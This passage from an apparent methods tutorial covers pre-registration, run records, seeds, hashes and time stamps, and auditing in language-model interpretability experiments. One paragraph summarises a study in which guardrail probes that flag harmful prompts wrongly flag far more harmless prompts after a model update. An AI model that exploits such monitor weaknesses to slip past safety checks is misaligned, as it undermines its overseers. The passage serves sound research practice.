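Sion then built new mazes that blocked this shortcut, and wrote gates and a statistical test before recording the activations. The first version of the test compared the share of pairs with both answers right against a chance level of 25%, which was far too low. The correct answer switches between the two mazes in each new pair, so a probe with no information that always gives opposite answers within a pair will get both right half the time. In simulations, such a probe passed the test every time. Sion found this before recording any activations and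 amended the test. Running the decision rule on simulated data with no effect takes little work, and it belongs in any plan that uses an unfamiliar statistic.

On the new mazes, the positive control first reached 0.399, below the required 0.80, so Sion treated the main result as inconclusive. With more mazes and a different layer, the control reached 0.886 and the main result was 0.521 (chance is 0.5, p = 0.18). Although the gates and the test were set before these results, Sion labels the results exploratory and did not run another sealed test. Such a test would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 with about 600 groups.

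### Writing new rules without changing an old verdict

A series of experiments often produces a surprise that the next experiment should test. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied model merging, which adds the weight changes from separately fine-tuned models to one base model. Interference is any difference between the merged model's behavior and the sum of the separate changes' effects. Zhu kept the plan in numbered versions, and the first five, 1.0 to 1.4, came before any results on activations.

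One prediction was that the layers would generate less interference when the prompts came in an instruction template, but they generated more with all three seeds. Version 1.5 of the plan leaves this as a failed prediction under the old rules and sets hypotheses and pass marks only for the next experiments. It also adds a rule for effects that are consistently opposite to the prediction, which the original plan had not covered. One of the new predictions was that deleting the interference would change the output much more on plain prompts than on templated ones, and the change was about 13 times as large on plain prompts.

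The new measurements used the same prompts and fine-tuned models as the old ones, and the old results had already suggested the hypotheses. Version 1.5 only kept those results from influencing the rules after the new results were known. Fresh prompts would have made the successful prediction stronger evidence. Zhu also discloses that one set of predictions came after two pilot runs but before the rest of a 1,296-run sweep.

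Zhu gave each of the 14 main predictions a level of confidence. Seven held, four failed and three were partly right. Ten of the 14 had numerical probabilities, which averaged 60%, and five of those ten held. Stating a probability takes a few seconds and shows readers which results surprised the researcher. That is hard to reconstruct honestly afterwards.

Some of the rules worked less well. Several required all three seeds to agree with the predicted direction, which happens one time in eight when there is no effect. Another measured the damage from merging as a fraction of the fine-tuned model's advantage over the base model. On the coding task, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the base model (0.917 against 0.958), so there was no advantage to divide by. Zhu followed the plan's wording and recorded the prediction as failed. "Unscorable" would have been more accurate, because the result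 doesn't show whether merging does damage.

Sometimes the inherited data can't answer the new question. A researcher who registered the second study in a series on quantisation (storing a model's weights with fewer bits) wanted to train a probe for signs of frustration in the model's replies. In the first study, 75.5% of the unquantised model's replies had scored exactly zero for frustration, which left the probe too little to learn from. The researcher needed new prompts, but registration should prevent researchers from rewriting prompts until they get the result they want. The researcher therefore set five targets for the spread of scores before the first pilot, and ran the pilots only on the unquantised model. The first set of prompts missed two targets and the second met all five. No quantised model had answered the new prompts by then, so the researcher could not have tuned them to produce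 a difference between the models.

### Which experiments to register

Most interpretability projects begin with exploring a model, before the researcher has a hypothesis to register. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who found registration impractical for most of their own projects because their best hypotheses came from looking at data. This is a good reason to leave exploration unregistered, but it doesn't justify leaving the follow-up unregistered, since by then the hypothesis exists. Gelman and Loken recommend a registered replication where obtaining new data is feasible.

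A deeper objection is that registration does not improve the ideas being tested. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite Szollosi and colleagues for this point and accept that a field with many unexplained effects might reasonably work on its theories first. The dispute about networks that combine permutations supports the objection, because both groups could have registered their own measures, passed their own tests, and still disagreed about how the network works.

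A single registered specification may also be an unlucky choice. The researcher can register several, as Mahale did with a whole grid, provided they also register how to combine the results. For experiment 3, they might add the four combinations of token and probe type from an earlier section, and claim that SAE features are no more than three points worse "however the probe is built" only if all four pass. Requiring all four to pass lowers the power, so the researcher would need still more statements or a more modest claim.

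A dishonest researcher can register several contradictory plans and reveal only the one that succeeded, or register an experiment that is already finished. With saved activations, running the experiment secretly beforehand can take just an afternoon. An honest researcher can also drift away from a plan without noticing. Van Miltenburg and colleagues treat changes to the plan as normal and ask only that the final paper list them with reasons. This helps only if somebody compares the paper with the plan.

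Pre-registration is little extra work for most researchers. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that it added little work to their own projects, and a researcher who fears that a competitor will take the idea can keep the plan private until publication. A series with a fixed pipeline requires even less work, because most fields in the registration stay the same from one experiment to the next. Experiment 2 changes only the model, so its registration needs little beyond the model's name, the scores already seen and the result that would count as a successful repeat. For experiment 3, the hard part is choosing the acceptable loss. If the researcher can't yet defend a number, it is better to run SAE features on the validation statements as an exploratory study and keep the sealed statements closed.

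## Recording what was done and checking someone else's record

The researcher recorded their plan in the registration for experiment 3. Readers of the paper also need to know what the researcher did, including what went wrong, and how much of that account they can check themselves.

### The run record

One record can serve the whole series if the researcher adds to it after every run. For experiment 2, it might look like this:

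| Entry | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|
| Split | Stored file with the identifier, template and part of all 2,000 statements, and the file's hash |
| Model | Name, and the identifier of the exact version of the weights |
| Extraction | Output of all 24 layers at the full stop, saved as 32-bit numbers |
| Grid and selection rule | 24 layers × 5 strengths; selection rule and tie-breakers as in experiment 1 |
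| Seeds | Split: none, because the templates are sorted by hash. Probe: 7 |
| Software and hardware | Version of every library, and the graphics card |
| Runs | Three: one crashed while saving activations, one loaded the wrong model version, one finished |
| Uses of the test statements | See the separate log |
| Deviations from the plan | Dated list, each marked "decided before the result" or "decided after the result" |

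The record needs the exact model version because one name can cover several sets of weights. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's cut-off to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In their 18 main comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Anyone who applies the saved probe from experiment 2 to updated weights could find nearly the same AUROC but a very different accuracy, because accuracy depends on a cut-off.

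The hashes of model files are easy to lose. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured how language models go wrong over 400-step tasks. Serval ran two of the larger models on a rented machine and did not record their file hashes before the machine was deleted. The paper lists this as a limitation.

Numerical precision matters less, but 16-bit numbers keep only about three significant digits. Reblitz-Richardson saved activations at 16 bits and fitted the probes at 32 bits. Rounding will rarely change a clear result, but it can change which of two configurations scores higher when their validation scores differ by a single statement.

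Failures belong in the record because they can change a score. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) compared ways of answering questions when a retrieved document contradicts what the model knows, scoring each by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. One baseline scored −46.3 in a run where 1,992 of 10,942 rows had failed, and −55.9 once the run was complete. Counting failed rows as zero would roughly explain the difference, since setting 18% of the rows to zero would change −55.9 to about −45.7. Without a count of failures, the baseline would have looked about ten points better than it was.

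Pham and Tran also kept a numbered list of deviations. After reading the scores, they found that their registered scoring program kept only the first item when an answer came as a list. A simple baseline scored −70.2 under that program and −40.2 under a corrected one, while their own system stayed at about −29. The correction cut their lead from about 41 points to 11. They report both versions and mark the corrected one as post hoc (decided after the result).

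Uses of the test statements need a log of their own:

| Date | Scored | What the researcher saw | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Winner of experiment 1 | 364 of 400 right | Plan for experiment 2 |
| 5 March | Same probe | The 36 wrong answers | A note that many concern small countries |
| 9 April | Winner of experiment 2 | 365 of 400 right | Plan for experiment 3 |

Serval disclosed three early looks in this way. Two experiments shared one registration, and the results of the first to finish were read when the other had completed 1, 5 and 10 of its 20 pairs of runs. The paper gives the approximate time of each look and states that nobody read the unfinished experiment's results early or changed its size.

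### A seed that nobody set

Reblitz-Richardson publishes a table that lists each random seed and the script that sets it. The seed for dividing the sentence pairs is 42 in all four datasets. For the probe's starting weights in the main runs, the entry is "unset (system entropy)", so the computer picked a number and nobody recorded it. Someone who reruns the code will get the same test sentences but a slightly different probe.

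The gap matters more here than for the regularised logistic regression in the running example, because Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe for 50 passes over the data with no regularisation. Training a probe this way can produce different final weights from run to run.

Whether an unknown seed matters for a finding depends on the size of the effect. Pairs whose moral sense depends on several words became readable at about step 5,000 (see the first section), an average over four seeds whose results ranged from 4,000 to 7,000. Single loaded words became readable far earlier, so an unknown seed is unlikely to reverse that order. Ungrammatical sentences became readable at step 6,000 in a run with an unset probe seed. That is within the four seeds' range, so it is uncertain whether these sentences became readable before or after the pairs.

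In the three repeat runs, one seed sets both the split and the probe's starting weights. These runs are enough to show how much the whole result varies, which is what Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know. Separating the effect of the split from that of the starting weights would take more runs, say nine, to combine three split seeds with three probe seeds. Recording a seed that the researcher didn't set is much easier, because PyTorch, the software used here, can report it.

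### What each kind of proof establishes

A researcher can hash a whole file as well as an identifier, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. If a registration matches its published hash, it has not changed since somebody computed that hash. Serval points out that a match does not prove when the registration was written. A researcher could write it after the experiment and hash it then.

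Most researchers keep their files in a repository, which stores each saved version as a commit. Pushing copies the commits to another server, such as GitHub. These steps and the more formal ones establish different things:

| Proof | What a reader can conclude | What the researcher could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is the one that somebody hashed | Written and hashed it after the result |
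| Private commit | The order of the versions, if the history is genuine | Set the computer's clock back or rewritten the history |
| Public push | The server had the file by the time in its log | Kept another version elsewhere |
| Third-party registry | The registry received the plan, or its hash, on that date | Filed other plans and mentioned only one |
| External time stamp | The file existed by that time | Time-stamped several conflicting plans |

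None of these proofs can show that the researcher had not already run the experiment in private.

Commit times are useful even when they don't support a claim of pre-registration. *LuthorSQL* (2026), on a model that turns questions into database queries, reports when each registration and its first result were committed. For one experiment both times are 21:45 on the same day, so the history provides no evidence that the plan came first. The registration for the next two runs followed at 22:11, so its author already knew the earlier result. The paper describes these times as its own records and states that future work will use an external registry.

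An external time stamp can arrive too late to show that a file predates the results. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors a file's hash in a Bitcoin block. It reports that the block preceded the first results in four steps of the study and came 5 to 22 minutes after them in three. Fitting 120 probes to saved activations may take less time than that, so the researcher should wait for the block to be confirmed before starting.

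Registries are slower to use but give a date that the researcher can't alter. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting unusual graphs, registered hashes of its files at four milestones, from the plan to the final results, on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry. Private commits cover the amendments between milestones and the follow-up work. Readers therefore have strong evidence for the order of the milestones but weaker evidence for when the amendments and follow-up work were done.

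A time stamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. To show that the file did not exist earlier, its contents must depend on a number that nobody could have known earlier. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, time-stamped the plan, then took 16 random bits from a later broadcast of a public random-number service. The bits decided which of two text formats went where in 320 requests to language models, so the final assignment must be later than the plan.

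### Code that rechecks the plan before each stage

A registration is of little use if the researcher later edits the code and forgets having done so. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, had the program check for such edits. The study tested whether a language model reports that some of its data never arrived. The model read 100 logs in which a query had not returned, and another model rated how openly it reported the gap.

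For the second phase, Rocchia pushed the plan, prompts and code to a public repository before the first measured request. At the start of each later stage, the program confirmed that:

- the plan and the code had not changed
- the public repository still marked the same commit as frozen
- the current files descended from the commit noted when the run was planned
- every stored result belonged to this frozen version
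- every verdict matched, by hash, the exact text that the judge had read

The program stopped if any check failed. The locked test set described in an earlier section protects the data in a similar way, but these checks also protect the plan, the code and the results.

GitHub's log gives outside evidence of the order in the second phase, when Rocchia's own labels for a sample of answers reached the server at 15:47 and the results at 15:55. In the first phase, labels and results arrived in the same push, so the log can't show which came first. Rocchia also notes that the program checks only the history it is given and can't rule out a parallel branch.

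The checks do not make a measurement valid. In the second phase, Rocchia agreed with the judging model on 11 of 15 answers (73%) in the category that decided the comparison, below the registered minimum of 80%. The comparison was not significant (p = 0.125), and Rocchia claims neither an effect nor its absence.

Frozen code can also differ from the plan it is meant to implement. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether language models compute intermediate values they never write. In one analysis, the plan required the model to get at least 50% of the problems right, but the frozen code required 90%. Merin corrected this after the first run. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a similar problem with the program that produced its verdict. The rule was two days older than the verdict, but the correction to the code came 42 seconds after the verdict.

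The researcher can catch such errors by running the code on invented results before freezing it. For experiment 3, the code should return "pass" for an interval from −0.02 to 0.04, "fail" for one from −0.08 to −0.04, and "unclear" for one from −0.05 to 0.01. The same script can compare the hashes of the split file, the plan and the code with the public ones. It can also add a line to the test log whenever it scores the test statements, so that nobody has to remember to do so.

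### A status for every analysis

A paper described as "pre-registered" usually contains some analyses that were not. Merin ends with a table that lists every analysis with its status and outcome, using four defined labels:

| Label | Merin's definition | Possible case in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Thresholds and labels frozen in a commit before the run | The −0.03 rule on the sealed statements |
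| Rule before running | Post hoc, but with the rule for reading the result written before seeing it | After a failed test, a check on whether long statements caused it, with the cut-off written first |
| Exploratory | Decision rule in the code before the data, without a frozen registration | A comparison of early and late layers by a rule already in the script |
| Pilot | Run before a registration to choose its design, with no decision rule | A trial on training statements to guess how often two probes disagree |

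Merin uses "exploratory" more strictly than usual. The term normally includes any analysis chosen while looking at the data, but Merin labels those analyses "post hoc, no rule". A paper that borrows the labels should therefore print their definitions. "Rule before running" also needs care, because researchers usually answer the question with the same data that prompted it.

The table needs room for a remark because a label can omit something important. Merin's first study of computed values measured 0.118 against a required threshold of 0.15. A second study was also pre-registered, but Merin set its threshold after seeing the first, and its word problems passed a lowered threshold of 0.025 without reaching 0.15. The table gives these details, without which the label "pre-registered, passed" would be accurate but misleading.

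Serval describes one test as developed on preliminary data rather than pre-registered, because three of the 20 episodes had suggested the criterion, although it was fixed before the other 17 were run. Serval reports a p-value of 0.00015 for all 20 episodes and 0.0012 for the 17 alone, both below the study's threshold of 0.01.

A long series of experiments also needs a count of what failed. Shire and Kim report all 137 entries in their registry, 107 of which stated a prediction. They also give totals for each claim. For example, the claim about repairing a probe after a model update rests on 23 entries: 12 held, 8 did not and 3 had no verdict. Readers who saw only the 12 would have a much better impression of the repairs.

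### Wording for a methods section that reuses a split

Most of this detail can go in an appendix, but a few facts belong in the main text because they change how readers should understand the score. For experiment 2, the researcher could write:

> We reused the 2,000 statements, their training, validation and test split, and the pipeline (version 1.4) from experiment 1, and changed only the model. We chose this model before seeing any test score, and tried no others. We used the 400 validation statements to choose one of 120 configurations. We had scored the test statements once before, with the winning configuration from experiment 1, and had read the 36 statements it got wrong. In experiment 2, we scored them once more and changed nothing after seeing the result. We use the test score to compare the two models, and have not measured accuracy on newly written statements.

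Each sentence has to be true, so the researcher should edit the paragraph to fit the log. If the researcher tried four models, the second sentence becomes "We tried four models and report all of them in the appendix." If they can't work out how many times they scored the test statements, they should write something like "at least five times; we did not keep a log".

### An audit of experiment 2

Suppose that a reviewer receives this invented report instead:

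> We repeated our experiment on a second model with the same data and method. The best probe, at layer 16, reached 91% accuracy on held-out statements, which matches our earlier result. The finding is stable across three seeds. We pre-registered our hypothesis, and our code is available.

The reviewer can take it phrase by phrase and ask what the claim would lose if the researcher had no answer.

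**Which statements were "held out"?** They could be the validation statements, since no probe trained on those. 91% would then be the best of 120 scores. At this accuracy, picking the best could have added up to 3.7 points if the configurations made independent errors, or up to 1.2 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. Without an answer, the reviewer should treat 91% as an upper estimate.

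"The same data" may not mean the same split, because the researcher may have shuffled the 2,000 statements again. If the new split put statements from the same template on both sides, leakage could have moved the score in either direction. Even without leakage, a new split would prevent a statement-by-statement comparison with experiment 1. Comparing the hashes of the two split files would show within a minute whether the split is the same.

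If two probes each score 91% on separate sets of 400 statements, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores is about ±4 points. If they share the same 400 statements and exactly one probe is right on 11% of them, the interval is about ±3.3 points. In both cases, equal scores don't rule out a real difference of three points. To calculate the second interval, the reviewer needs both probes' answers to every statement.

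**How many models did the researcher try?** Suppose each model has a one-in-four chance of matching experiment 1. If the researcher tried four and reported the one that matched, the chance of finding at least one match was $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$. The researcher would have to weaken the claim from "the result holds on a second model" to "it holds on at least one of four".

**What did the three seeds change?** If they changed only the starting point of a logistic regression, the scores had to agree, so reporting that they did adds nothing. Agreement is informative if the seeds changed the division into training and validation parts. If they also changed the test part, the reviewer needs to know which of the three scores is the 91%.

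**What exactly did the researcher pre-register, and when?** The prediction "A linear probe will separate true from false statements in the second model" would count as confirmed at 55% accuracy, which is significantly above chance on 400 statements. Confirming it would support a claim that the probe does better than guessing, but not that it matches the first model's result. The reviewer should also compare the date of the first result with the earliest date on which an outside party recorded the plan. If the only evidence is a hash or a private commit, the reviewer has to trust the researcher about which came first.

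The record should include the model's version and a run log as well as the code. The same code may load different weights next year if the version isn't specified. Without a log, a reader can't tell whether a score of 91% came from the first attempt or from the third, after the researcher had switched the token position from the last word to the full stop. If test scores prompted that switch, the 91% is partly a result of searching for a position that scored well on the test set.

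The researcher can still fill some of these gaps by rerunning the code with a stated model version, split file and seed, and saving every answer. A rerun can't recover how many models they tried, how often they looked at the test statements or when they wrote the plan. If those facts are missing, the reviewer can ask for one score on statements written after the original experiment, with the probe and the cut-off unchanged.
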